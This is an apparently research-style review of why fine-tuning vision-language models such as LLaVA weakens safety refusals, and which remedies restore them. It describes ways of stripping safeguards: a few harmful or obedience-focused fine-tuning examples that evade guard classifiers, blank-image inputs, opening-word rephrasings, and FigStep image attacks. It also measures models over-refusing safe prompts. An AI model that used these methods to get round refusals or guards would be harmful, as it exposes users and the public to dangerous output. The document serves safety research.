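Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on text. After training on 10 to 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers, both models lost most of their refusals, including on requests unlike those in the examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples was enough to cause this and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets, including LLaVA-Instruct, also weakened refusals, but less.

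A harmful item therefore does far more damage, on average, than a harmless one. But LLaVA's instruction data has about 2,700 unflagged items for every flagged one, so harmless items could still cause most of the total damage even if each has a tiny effect.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared harmless and partly harmful versions of the same text data. They first trained the pretrained seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school maths, sentiment analysis of film reviews or Python code. In a second set of runs, they replaced 10% of the task data with harmful question-answer pairs. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to three sets of harmful prompts.

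| Task | ASR after harmless data | ASR with 10% harmful data | Odds of a harmful answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 66.0% | 76.7% | 1.7 |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.2% | 78.3% | 55 |
| Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% | 7.7 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, compares odds because a model that already fails on 66% of prompts has less room to get worse. Even when measured by odds, the harmful examples had a much larger effect in the sentiment runs than in the maths runs. The share of the safety loss that comes from harmful data therefore depends on the harmless data it is mixed with.

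The sentiment result is the best evidence for blaming harmful examples in LLaVA. The sentiment task has only two possible labels as answers, and about 70% of LLaVA's items also have very short answers. If short answers about photographs affect refusals as little as sentiment labels do, the harmful conversations could cause much of LLaVA's loss of safety despite their small number. However, the sentiment run trained on far more harmful data than LLaVA did. It used 500 harmful items three times in batches of five, equivalent to 300 fully harmful batches, while the flagged LLaVA items amount to about 1.9.

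Some training examples are hard to class as either harmful or harmless. Qi and colleagues wrote 10 examples with no toxic content that trained a model to put obedience first, and both models they fine-tuned on these examples then complied with almost any harmful instruction. A guard classifier would probably pass such examples. An auditor would then attribute their effect to fine-tuning itself, although removing the 10 examples would have prevented it.

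### The case for forgetting

Llama 2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.0% after fine-tuning on school maths alone, which contains nothing harmful. Overlooked harmful examples are a much less plausible explanation here than they are for LLaVA's data, which includes 40,000 conversations from a public website.

Qi and colleagues suggest two ways that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less safe. Training on a new task may change weights that the model needs for refusals, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Harmless examples may also make the model more compliant in general.

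One of the methods that Alssum and colleagues tested, A-GEM, gives some evidence about how harmless data causes the loss. It keeps a small set of refusals, 5% of the size of the task data, and computes their gradient g_safe. If the gradient g of a training batch points against it, so that g·g_safe is negative, the method replaces g with

g − (g·g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

This removes only the part of the update that would make the stored refusals less likely. The ASR after harmless maths training fell from 66.0% to 0.9%, while the share of maths problems solved fell only from 24.8% to 22.6%. Harmless examples therefore seem to weaken refusals through a small part of each update that contributes little to learning maths.

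When 10% of the data was harmful, the same method left an attack success rate of 16.6% on maths. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between harmful answers and refusals. The stored refusals may also have covered too few of the subjects in the harmful data.

These runs may exaggerate how quickly a VLLM forgets its safety training, because the model they used had learned to refuse from 10,000 examples, whereas Llama-2-Chat went through several rounds of safety training. The runs show that harmless data can cause a large loss of safety, but testing whether this happens in LLaVA requires the real image data and an established chat model.

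### Training on filtered LLaVA data

Lee, Kim and colleagues ran such a test in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2025), with results first released in a 2024 preprint. They filtered both LLaVA datasets, the captions for the first training stage and the instructions for the second. They checked the questions and answers with Llama Guard 3 and the images with a "not safe for work" classifier, and removed any item that either one flagged.

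They then followed the LLaVA-v1.5 recipe with Llama-2-Chat 7B as the base language model, training all of its weights in the second stage. They halved the batch size to 64 and kept the same peak learning rate. Llama Guard 3 also judged the answers.

| Test | Llama-2-Chat 7B | After training on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, typed requests (ASR) | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak, typed requests (ASR) | 10.9% | 58.1% |
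| Average for typed requests (ASR) | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, with images (ASR) | – | 96.4% |
| SIUO, with images (ASR) | – | 96.0% |
| FigStep, with images (ASR) | – | 97.6% |
| Average with images (ASR) | – | 96.2% |
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 68.0% | 19.6% |

The attack success rate (ASR) on typed requests rose as training went on. Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety comes from the adaptation process itself, not just from the quality of the data, and they call the loss inevitable.

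The average for typed prompts mostly reflects WildJailbreak, since the published averages fit the separate scores only if that test has nearly nine tenths of the weight. On SORRY-Bench the rise was about 20 points, less than half of the 44-point rise in the average. That is still a fourfold increase, so the conclusion holds without WildJailbreak, though the measured loss of safety is much smaller.

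General abilities barely changed. The average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages was 51.4% both before and after training. If fine-tuning had overwritten the model's earlier learning indiscriminately, these scores should have fallen too. Refusals seem unusually easy to lose, perhaps because they depend mainly on the first few tokens or because harmless examples train the model to comply. But other VLLMs may lose general knowledge too, since LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 12 points below Vicuna on MMLU in Zong and colleagues' tests.

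### Which layers change, and which ones matter

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-2-Chat 7B. *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studied text-only models and identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising and refusing malicious requests. Lee and colleagues asked whether training on images changes these layers.

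They gave harmful questions to the original Llama-2-Chat and to their VLLM at different points in training. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states (the activations at the last position). The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. In layers 6 to 14, it was already fairly low after 400 updates, about 4% of the way through training.

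This comparison is weak evidence about refusals. The hidden state at layer 10 depends on the weights of all earlier layers, so a low similarity there doesn't show that layer 10 itself changed. The hidden states changed even more at layers outside the supposed safety region. Lee and colleagues also used only harmful questions, and the hidden states may have diverged just as much on harmless ones, such as questions about cooking.

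Their freezing test is more informative because it changes the training. They kept the weights of some layers fixed in the second stage and trained the rest on the same filtered data.

| Frozen layers | Typed requests (ASR) | Requests with images (ASR) | XSTest safe prompts refused | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
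| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the ASR on typed requests by 17.3 points without reducing accuracy on image questions. Freezing layers 15 to 31 didn't help, although it froze almost twice as many layers, so the benefit can't come simply from training fewer weights. Keeping the model's original weights in or near layers 6 to 14 seems to matter.

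Even so, the model with those layers frozen remained far less safe than Llama-2-Chat: its ASR was 41.3%, compared with 10.4%. Freezing recovered about 36% of the loss on typed requests and made little difference with images. Training another block of nine layers under the same conditions, such as 15 to 23, would show how specific the effect is.

The test locates part of the change but can't identify its cause. Either harmful or harmless examples could weaken refusals through layers 6 to 14, and all four runs used the same filtered data.

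### Why the filtered run doesn't settle the question

To measure the contribution of harmful data, Lee and colleagues needed to train a second model in the same way on unfiltered data, but they report no such model for Llama-2-Chat. The 44-point rise they found is the effect of fine-tuning on the filtered data, and unfiltered data might have produced a rise of 45 points or 70.

Lee and colleagues also trained a version with Vicuna-v1.5 on filtered data and tested the released LLaVA-v1.5, which was trained on unfiltered data. The two models could have served as a rough comparison, but their scores, reported in separate tables, are identical: 58.7% on typed requests, 97.3% with images, 25.3% for false refusals and 61.1% for accuracy on image questions. Two training runs are very unlikely to agree to one decimal place on all four. The researchers may have entered one model's scores in both tables,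 or tested the released LLaVA in both cases. Until they clarify this, the match shouldn't count as evidence that filtering has no effect.

A similar problem affects the freezing test. The fully trained Llama-2 model has an ASR of 54.4% on typed requests in the main results but 58.6% in the freezing results. Its image ASR and false refusal rate also differ, while its accuracy on image questions is 64.3% in both. The safety scores in the freezing table are almost the same as Vicuna's, so the two models' scores may have been mixed up. A second training run could also explain the gap. If the starting point is 54.4%, freezing layers 6 to 14 lowers the ASR by 13.1 points and recovers about 30% of the lost safety, so freezing still helps, but less than it does with a starting point of 58.6%.

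The filter probably also missed some harmful items. Lee and colleagues don't say how many items it removed, but their results run to step 10,000, which takes about 640,000 items at 64 per step. If they started with LLaVA's 665,000 instruction items, the filter removed at most about 25,000, or 4%, but this limit doesn't show how many harmful items remained.

Even a small number of missed items could matter. Counted in batches, 128 missed items would roughly match the two harmful updates that raised the same base model's ASR by about 21 points in the 2024 experiment on shallow alignment. Missed items are probably milder than the ones in that experiment, and later training could overwrite their effect, so they are unlikely to explain most of a 44-point rise, but they could explain some of it.

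The system prompt is another possible cause. Lee and colleagues report that Llama-2-Chat *refused* 68.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, whereas Zong and colleagues found that it *answered* 68.4% of them. A more cautious system prompt could explain the higher refusal rate. If Lee and colleagues used such a prompt for Llama-2-Chat but LLaVA's usual prompt for the VLLM, part of the 44-point difference came from the prompt. They don't specify either prompt in their description of the evaluation. They also describe two ways of scoring refusals, phrase matching in the main text and GPT-4 in the appendix.

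Lee and colleagues' image scores, including the 96.2% for their own VLLM, may be closer to the share of prompts the model didn't refuse than to the share of answers that were harmful. They name Llama Guard 3 as their judge and report an average of 97.3% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on three image tests, including MM-SafetyBench. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same model scored about 34% on MM-SafetyBench with Llama Guard 3 but 96% with phrase matching. Lee and colleagues' average could not be so high if their MM-SafetyBench score were near 34%, unless that benchmark had almost no weight.

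There is still good evidence that a VLLM can lose many of its refusals after training on data with most of the harmful items removed, which agrees with the maths and code results on text-only models. This doesn't show that the harmful items hardly matter, because testing that would require a matched run on the unfiltered data.

### The case for image inputs

Adding a picture to a harmful request changes the input but not the model's weights. If the model refuses the typed request but answers it with a picture attached, then neither harmful data nor forgetting has removed its refusals entirely.

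In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 malicious requests with harmless images. The requests make sense without the images, so they could replace an image with a blank one, with a caption, or with nothing. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge the answers.

| Model | Original image | Blank image | Caption instead of image | Request alone |
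|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 61.53% | 56.87% | 5.52% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 31.80% | 38.51% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 52.36% | 5.32% | 4.13% |

Adding a blank image to the request raised the attack success rate of LLaVA-v1.5-7B by 55 percentage points. The content of the image mattered much less, and the 13B model was less safe with a blank image than with the original image. The results with captions also show that extra information about the scene wasn't the main problem.

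Liu and colleagues describe the text-only scores as those of the base language model, but they come from the fine-tuned VLLM with the image left out. So the model still refused 98% of these typed requests after instruction fine-tuning, including on any harmful examples, had changed its weights. Adding an image had a smaller effect on 330 jailbreak prompts, where a blank image raised the 7B model's ASR from 12.73% to 23.94%.

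The usual explanation for the loss of safety is the modality gap, a separation between the model's internal representations of images and text. Liu and colleagues plotted the hidden state at the last input token along its two main directions of variation, and inputs with images formed a separate group from text-only inputs. They propose that the image moves the hidden state away from the region in which the base model learned to refuse. *VLM-Guard* (2025) also attributes the loss to this gap, which it says blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

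Liu and colleagues tested the idea by reversing the shift. Let h_image be the hidden state for the full input, h_text the state for the request alone and h_blank the state with a meaningless image. Their corrected state is

h = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

where α sets the strength. Correcting each request separately lowered the ASR of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, with a loss of about two points on each of two tests of usefulness. This is fairly strong evidence that the model still has refusals and that the image stops it from using them. (The paper's final formula has the opposite sign to this derivation, so anyone repeating the test should check the direction.)

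Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, asked whether models with a larger gap are less safe. They measured it with the modality integration rate:

MIR = log Σₖ FID(image tokens at layer k, text tokens at layer k)

FID measures the distance between two groups of vectors by comparing their averages and spread, after adjusting for scale and removing outliers. MIR measured after instruction fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers. MIR measured after the first training stage had a correlation of 0.78 with the finished models' share of unsafe answers.

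These correlations come from very few models. Yang and colleagues refer to five but name four. With five independent models, the p-values would be about 0.18 and 0.12, so chance could easily produce correlations this strong. The models also differ in their training data, which could affect both the gap and the refusals.

Their intervention is better evidence. They added a penalty on the average squared distance between image and text tokens during the first stage, then did instruction fine-tuning as usual. With the penalty, a LoRA version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 44.8% of the time on average across seven image tests, down from 50.4%. Vicuna's rate on text alone was 12.4%, so the penalty closed about 15% of the gap. The rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on one set of harmful requests with real photographs, but hardly changed on FigStep.

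Since both models received the same instruction data, the improvement can't come from removing harmful examples. It may be small because the penalty left much of the gap in place, or because the gap is only one reason why images weaken refusals.

The instruction data itself could be another reason. Nearly every LLaVA item with an image shows the model doing what the user asked, so the model may learn to treat an image as a sign that it should answer. If so, a blank image would raise the attack success rate because of a habit learned from harmless examples, not because refusal training never covered images.

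Testing the model after the first stage, before the language model's weights change, could separate these explanations. If adding a blank image already weakens refusals at that point, harmful instruction data and forgetting in the language model can't be the cause. If the effect appears only during instruction fine-tuning, the training examples must contribute.

Yang and colleagues used public LLaVA checkpoints from this stage to measure the gap, but they tested safety only after fine-tuning, because the earlier models don't follow instructions well. An auditor could avoid much of this problem by comparing the probability of a refusal's first token with and without the image.

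### Matching results to causes

The table lists the results that best indicate each cause. "Typed ASR" is the ASR for requests without an image, and "random removal" means retraining after removing similar unflagged items.

| Result | Most likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering brings the typed ASR close to the base model's, but random removal doesn't | Harmful examples | Whether a scorer other than the filtering classifier agrees |
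| Filtering and random removal leave the typed ASR equally high | Forgetting | Whether a sample of the unflagged items contains harmful answers |
| The typed ASR jumps soon after batches with flagged items | Harmful examples | Whether moving those items to another point in training moves the jump |
| The typed ASR rises steadily during filtered training | Forgetting | Whether harmful items remain spread through the data |
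| The typed ASR matches the base model's, but a blank image raises it | Image inputs | Whether a caption has the same effect |
| A blank image weakens refusals before instruction fine-tuning | Gap between image and text representations | Whether the answers are coherent |
| A blank image weakens refusals only after instruction fine-tuning | Compliance learned from examples with images | Whether filtering reduces the effect |
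| A blank image has little effect, but a picture of the written request does | Failure to recognise harm in images | Whether the model refuses the same words when typed |

Most VLLMs will probably show several of these patterns. The available results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B fit all three explanations to some degree. Its typed ASR is higher than Vicuna's, removing the flagged items appears to lower it somewhat, and adding a blank image raises ASR sharply on VLSafe. The published studies used different prompts, judges and training runs, so subtracting one paper's score from another's wouldn't reliably show how much each cause contributes.

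### The two-by-two experiment

One experiment could measure all three effects on the same scale. The auditor trains the VLLM on filtered and unfiltered data, then gives both versions the same harmful requests, once as text only and once with a blank image. The base language model receives the typed requests as well. If B is its ASR, the experiment has four other results:

| Training data | Text only | With a blank image |
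|---|---|---|
| Filtered | F_text | F_image |
| Unfiltered | U_text | U_image |

The effects follow by subtraction:

- forgetting = F_text − B
- harmful examples = U_text − F_text
- image input = F_image − F_text
- extra effect of harmful examples with images = (U_image − F_image) − (U_text − F_text)

The four effects add up to U_image − B, the full difference between the base model and the ordinary VLLM when it is given an image. Suppose B is 10%, F_text 30%, U_text 36%, F_image 55% and U_image 70%. Forgetting accounts for 20 points, harmful examples for 6 and the image for 25. The remaining 9 points come from harmful examples doing more damage when an image is present. An auditor who tested only typed requests would estimate the effect of the harmful data at 6 points, but it is 15 points when requests include images.

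Lee and colleagues' results give a B of 10.4% and an F_text of 54.4% for Llama-2-Chat. Their image score can't be used as F_image because it was measured on different requests. Their results also lack both cells for unfiltered data.

VLSafe suits this experiment because its requests don't depend on the images. A test on which the filtered model already answers 96% of the prompts would leave too little room to measure the effect of harmful data. As in the earlier tests, the auditor should use one system prompt for every model, a judge that didn't filter the data, and harmless replacements for the flagged items.

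F_text − B also includes the effect of any harmful items that the filter missed, so it is an upper estimate of forgetting. A third version of the data, filtered with several guards at a lower threshold, would help estimate this error. If the stricter filter hardly changes F_text, the missed items probably have little effect, unless all the guards miss the same ones.

To find out whether training on images does more damage than training on text, the auditor can repeat both runs with a caption in place of every image, keeping the questions and answers the same. If the typed ASR is about as high after training on captions, ordinary fine-tuning on text is enough to explain the loss of safety on typed requests. If it is much lower, something about training with images makes that loss worse.

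With four seeds for each version, the basic experiment takes 160 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and the caption runs would at most double that. Estimating the extra effect of harmful examples with images combines four uncertain attack success rates (ASRs) instead of two, so it needs about twice as many seeds for the same precision if the scores vary independently.

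## Choosing a remedy once the cause is known

Filtering out harmful examples can undo only the damage those examples did, and in LLaVA-v1.5 it recovered only part of the lost safety. To recover more, a developer can mix safety data into the instruction data, fine-tune the finished model on safety data, or average the weights of a safer model with those of a more capable one.

### How far filtering goes

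In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) filtered the data for both of LLaVA's training stages. They used Llama Guard 3 Vision to check each image, question and answer together, then trained new models on the examples that passed. On harmful requests from the VLGuard test set, the 7B model's attack success rate (ASR) was 64.25% with the original data and 65.66% with the filtered data. For the 13B model and the two LoRA versions, ASR rose or fell by less than three percentage points.

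Zong and colleagues had more success on FigStep, which tests models with questions written inside pictures. Cleaning lowered their 7B model's score by 16 points, while the corresponding model in *Safety Mirage* stayed at 62%. The *Safety Mirage* result is less precise, since all the FigStep scores in that paper are even percentages, which suggests a sample of 50 questions instead of 500. The filters also differed, and Llama Guard 3 Vision did very badly when Helff and colleagues gave it pictures alone. Filtering is still worth doing before the next training run, but its benefit is too uncertain for it to be the only remedy.

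### Adding VLGuard to the training data, or using it afterwards

Besides its test set, VLGuard has a training set of 2,000 images, of which 977 are harmful and 1,023 are harmless according to the main text (an appendix table swaps the two numbers). GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the instructions and responses. Each harmful image has one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem. Each harmless image has a harmless instruction with an ordinary answer and a harmful instruction with a refusal. This gives about 3,000 instruction-response pairs.

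Zong and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways. In mixed tuning, they added it to LLaVA's original instruction data, where it made up 0.3% of the total, and trained with the usual settings. In later tuning, they trained the finished model for three passes on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary items from the original data. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, later tuning took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. The table shows the share of prompts that the fully fine-tuned 7B model answered.

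| Test | Original | Mixed tuning | Later tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.45% | 0.19% | 0% |
| AdvBench under pressure to agree | 78.27% | 10.58% | 13.08% |
| XSTest unsafe | 26.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| XSTest safe (higher is better) | 91.2% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| FigStep | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VLGuard, harmful request with harmless image | 87.46% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.62% | 0.90% | 0.23% |

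Both methods did much better than cleaning. The cleaned 7B model answered about as many safe XSTest prompts as the model with mixed tuning, but more than five times as many unsafe ones. Mixed tuning worked when Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to the original, uncleaned data, so a developer may not need to find every harmful item first. They don't report a run that combined cleaning with safety data, so it's unclear whether also removing the harmful items would help.

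Mixed tuning looks less effective on typed requests when Llama Guard scores the answers. By that measure, it lowered the 7B model's ASR on the unsafe XSTest prompts only from 11% to 8%, the same as cleaning did. Llama Guard also classified 10% of the mixed LoRA model's AdvBench answers as harmful, although only 0.19% lacked a refusal phrase. Both scorers show a large improvement on FigStep and on the prompts that press the model to agree.

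After tuning on VLGuard alone, without the 5,000 ordinary items, the model answered only 41.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. Adding 5,000 text-only items from Alpaca worked as well as adding the LLaVA items (81.1% answered), so the ordinary data doesn't have to come from the model's own training set. Scores on image questions barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the false refusals.

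The safety data needs to include images too. Zong and colleagues repeated the later tuning with a text-only safety dataset and the same 5,000 ordinary items. The rate on plain AdvBench fell to 0%, but the rate on FigStep fell only to 87%. The safety examples don't have to cover every subject, though. A model tuned on 500 VLGuard images, none of them about privacy, still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test.

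### Why Lee and colleagues found worse results

Lee and colleagues also tried adding VLGuard to LLaVA's instruction data and training on VLGuard afterwards, and reported serious problems with both. They started from filtered data and tried two base language models. "Image accuracy" is the average score on three multiple-choice image tests.

| Base model and tuning | Typed requests (ASR) | Requests with images (ASR) | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Image accuracy |
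|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, no safety data | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat, mixed | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat, later | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Vicuna-v1.5, no safety data | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna-v1.5, mixed | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| Vicuna-v1.5, later | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |

Mixed tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of FigStep, an image-based attack, to 0% in both studies, but their results differ for typed requests. The base model can't explain the difference, because mixing in VLGuard left the ASR for typed requests at 51.1% with Vicuna, which Zong and colleagues also used.

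The choice of tests explains more. Lee and colleagues' average for typed requests mostly reflects WildJailbreak, whose prompts imitate the varied jailbreaks people have tried on chatbots. With Llama-2-Chat, mixed tuning lowered the ASR on that test from 58.1% to 48.6%, recovering 20% of the safety lost by training on images. On SORRY-Bench, whose requests are plainer, the ASR fell from 26.2% to 15.8%, recovering 53%. Zong and colleagues used plain requests and one fixed way of pressing the model to agree. VLGuard seems to restore refusals of plain requests much better than refusals of disguised ones. Running WildJailbreak on Zong and colleagues' mixed model would test this directly.

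Later tuning also worked on WildJailbreak (0.7%), but it led to many false refusals. Here the base model does matter. Llama-2-Chat already refused 68.0% of the safe prompts before it had seen any images, so its rate of 73.2% after later tuning is only a small increase, whereas Vicuna's rate rose from 27.3% to 92.8%. The likely cause is a lack of ordinary data, because Lee and colleagues describe this stage as training on VLGuard and mention no ordinary items. Zong and colleagues' model, trained with VLGuard alone, refused 58.4% of the same prompts.

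The reported loss of helpfulness comes largely from one benchmark score. After later tuning, the Llama-2-Chat version scored 60.1% on MMBench, 64.3% on SEEDBench and 2.01% on MME. Without MME, its average fell from 66.2% before safety tuning to 62.2%, a loss of 4 points instead of 22. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.01% probably means that the model refused or answered in a form the scorer couldn't read. A developer could correct that fault with a few short-answer examples. The Vicuna version lost about the same amount on average, perhaps for the same reason.

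### Merging weights

Lee and colleagues prefer a third remedy. They fine-tuned one copy of their VLLM on VLGuard and another on 46,000 conversations about images, then averaged the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = α·θ_safe + (1 − α)·θ_chat

The best value of α was 0.4. Both copies started from the same weights θ₀, so each can be written as θ₀ plus the change that its training made:

θ_merged = θ₀ + 0.4·Δ_safe + 0.6·Δ_chat

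The merged model therefore contains 40% of the change from safety tuning. With Llama-2-Chat as the base, its ASR was 0.31% on typed requests and 0.72% with images, about as low as with the full change. Its average image accuracy was 61.6%, which would be impossible if its MME score were still near 2%, so merging must have repaired most of that fault. The more elaborate merging methods TIES and DARE did slightly worse.

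Vicuna gives a better test of false refusals because the base model doesn't already refuse most safe prompts. Merging cut false refusals from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept the ASR near 1%. However, image accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 61.9% for the copy trained on conversations. For a model built like LLaVA, merging was therefore a much worse tradeoff than the Llama results suggest.

Lee and colleagues chose α using the same benchmarks they report, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new tests. The score they used to choose it also did not count false refusals. They did not compare merging with the obvious alternative of adding ordinary items to the safety data, which might prevent most of the false refusals that merging has to repair.

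Merging needs very little computation once both models exist, and it lets a developer adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness without further training. It works less reliably between models with different training histories. When Lee and colleagues merged the safe model with one built on Tulu 2, which is also derived from Llama 2, image accuracy stayed the same but the ASR rose to 1.2% on typed requests and 1.8% with images.

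### Whether the safety data has to be about harm

Safety data is laborious to collect, and it may work mainly by showing the model that it can refuse when there is an image. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang and colleagues first tested this by training models on degraded versions of VLGuard. They replaced its images with random harmless ones, cut every refusal to a single sentence, or dropped the harmless questions. None of these changes mattered much for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and the attack success rate on FigStep was 0% every time. Images did matter for one of the four models, a newer LLaVA built on Llama 3, which answered 38.4% of the FigStep requests after training with random images.

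They then used data with no harmful content. They took 2,000 conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", and added 5,000 ordinary LLaVA items.

| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Original | VLGuard | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (ASR) | 96.37% | 0.18% | 5.60% |
| FigStep (ASR) | 100% | 0% | 0.20% |
| XSTest unsafe prompts refused | 75.5% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
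| XSTest safe prompts answered | 92.0% | 77.2% | 90.4% |

Refusals made up 28.6% of this training data. If the model had only learned to refuse at that rate, it would still have answered about 70% of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already recognise harmful requests with images, but instruction fine-tuning had trained it to comply whenever a request included an image. This supports the view that LLaVA's ability to refuse is suppressed rather than lost.

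The model could instead have learned to refuse when an image looked unfamiliar, because all the refusals in its training data came with medical images and nearly all the ordinary answers came with LLaVA's usual photographs. On MMInstruct, a set of harmless image questions from another source, it complied with 88.4%, compared with 99% after training on VLGuard. Unfamiliar images could also have triggered some of its refusals on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. Testing it on pictures of harmless written instructions would show how many.

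The shortcut has two limits. It did little for typed requests, raising refusals of unsafe prompts by only 6.5 points, against 21 with VLGuard. It also failed when Wang and colleagues mixed such refusals into the full instruction data. At 2% of the data, or about 13,000 items, the ASR was 58.9% on MM-SafetyBench and 99.4% on FigStep, and at 5% it was no better. VLGuard brought the FigStep ASR to 0% at 0.3% of the data. So a team seems to need examples about harm if it adds safety data during the main training run. Much cruder data can be enough if the team tunes afterwards and cares only about requests with images.

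### Refusals learned from superficial cues

A model can also learn the wrong cue from good examples. Chen and colleagues found that "What" opens more than 80% of the harmless questions in VLGuard, while "Share" occurs only in harmful ones. They rewrote each harmful test question in three ways that began with "What" and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. They also rewrote harmless questions to begin with "Share".

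| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Harmful requests (ASR) | Rewritten with "What" | Harmless requests refused | Rewritten with "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Mixed tuning | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| Later tuning | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% |

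Allowing three attempts would raise any model's ASR somewhat, but paraphrases without "What" had little effect, so the opening word matters. The tuned models remained safer than the original even after the rewriting. But a test phrased like the training data greatly overstates how well VLGuard works, and Zong and colleagues' 0.90% result has this problem.

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful content without showing it any refusals. In their version of RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the loss on a harmful item x is

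‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the model's internal representation of the item, v is a fixed random vector and c sets its size. Training pushes harmful material towards a meaningless state, while a second loss on ordinary data preserves the model's other abilities. Accuracy on image questions fell by about one or two points.

However, the unlearned model explicitly refused only 4.75% of the harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%. The judge's instructions count vague or nonsensical text as irrelevant, so the model may seem safe partly because it produces gibberish. People who ask for something dangerous get no explanation, and if the model mistakes a harmless question for a harmful one, the user may not realise that anything has gone wrong. The experiments also don't cover text-only requests.

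Balancing the safety data is a simpler precaution. Before training, a developer can count the opening words of the questions and rewrite some questions until each common opening leads to answers about as often as to refusals. Other cues, such as length or subject, could remain, so the test set should contain paraphrases from a different writer.

### SPA-VL and HoliSafe

Two larger safety datasets take different approaches. SPA-VL gives two answers to each question about an image, one preferred and one rejected. Developers can use such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b to the same input, the loss is

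L = −log σ(β[log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))])

where p₀ is the model's probability before this training, p is the current one, σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how far the model may move. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Ordinary safety tuning has only the refusal to imitate, whereas DPO also trains against a specific bad answer.

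Lee and colleagues tried this on a VLLM built on Tulu 2. The ASR fell from 64.7% to 19.5% on typed requests and from 95.4% to 14.0% with images, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 14.4% to 42.0%. DPO with text-only preferences lowered the ASR with images to just 90.8%, which is further evidence that text-only data does little for image requests. SPA-VL improved safety on typed requests more than mixing in VLGuard did for the other two base models, but the repair was far from complete.

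Training on preference data doesn't stop a model from relying on superficial cues either. Chen and colleagues tested a LLaVA model trained with PPO, another preference method, on 30,000 SPA-VL items. "Please" is rare in SPA-VL's questions, and adding it to the start of harmful requests raised the ASR from about 12% to nearly 30% with one rewrite.

HoliSafe includes pairs of harmless images and harmless text that become dangerous in combination, a category VLGuard lacks. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) lists this as one of HoliSafe's five kinds of example, which are defined by whether the image, the text and the two together are safe. The gap in VLGuard may be why mixed tuning on Llama-2-Chat left an ASR of 39.5% on SIUO, which tests such combinations, even though it brought the ASR on FigStep to 0%.

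But HoliSafe's wording may reveal which cases are dangerous. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested how well 14 VLLMs could separate HoliSafe's dangerous combinations from entirely safe cases, using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dangerous case above a random safe one. If the danger arose only from the combination, the text alone should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The best model reached 0.914 on text alone, and seven of the 14 did better without the scene than with it. The audit doesn't test what models learn from training on HoliSafe, but a developer who trains on the dataset should check that the tuned model changes its answer when the image changes and the words stay the same.

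### A worked choice

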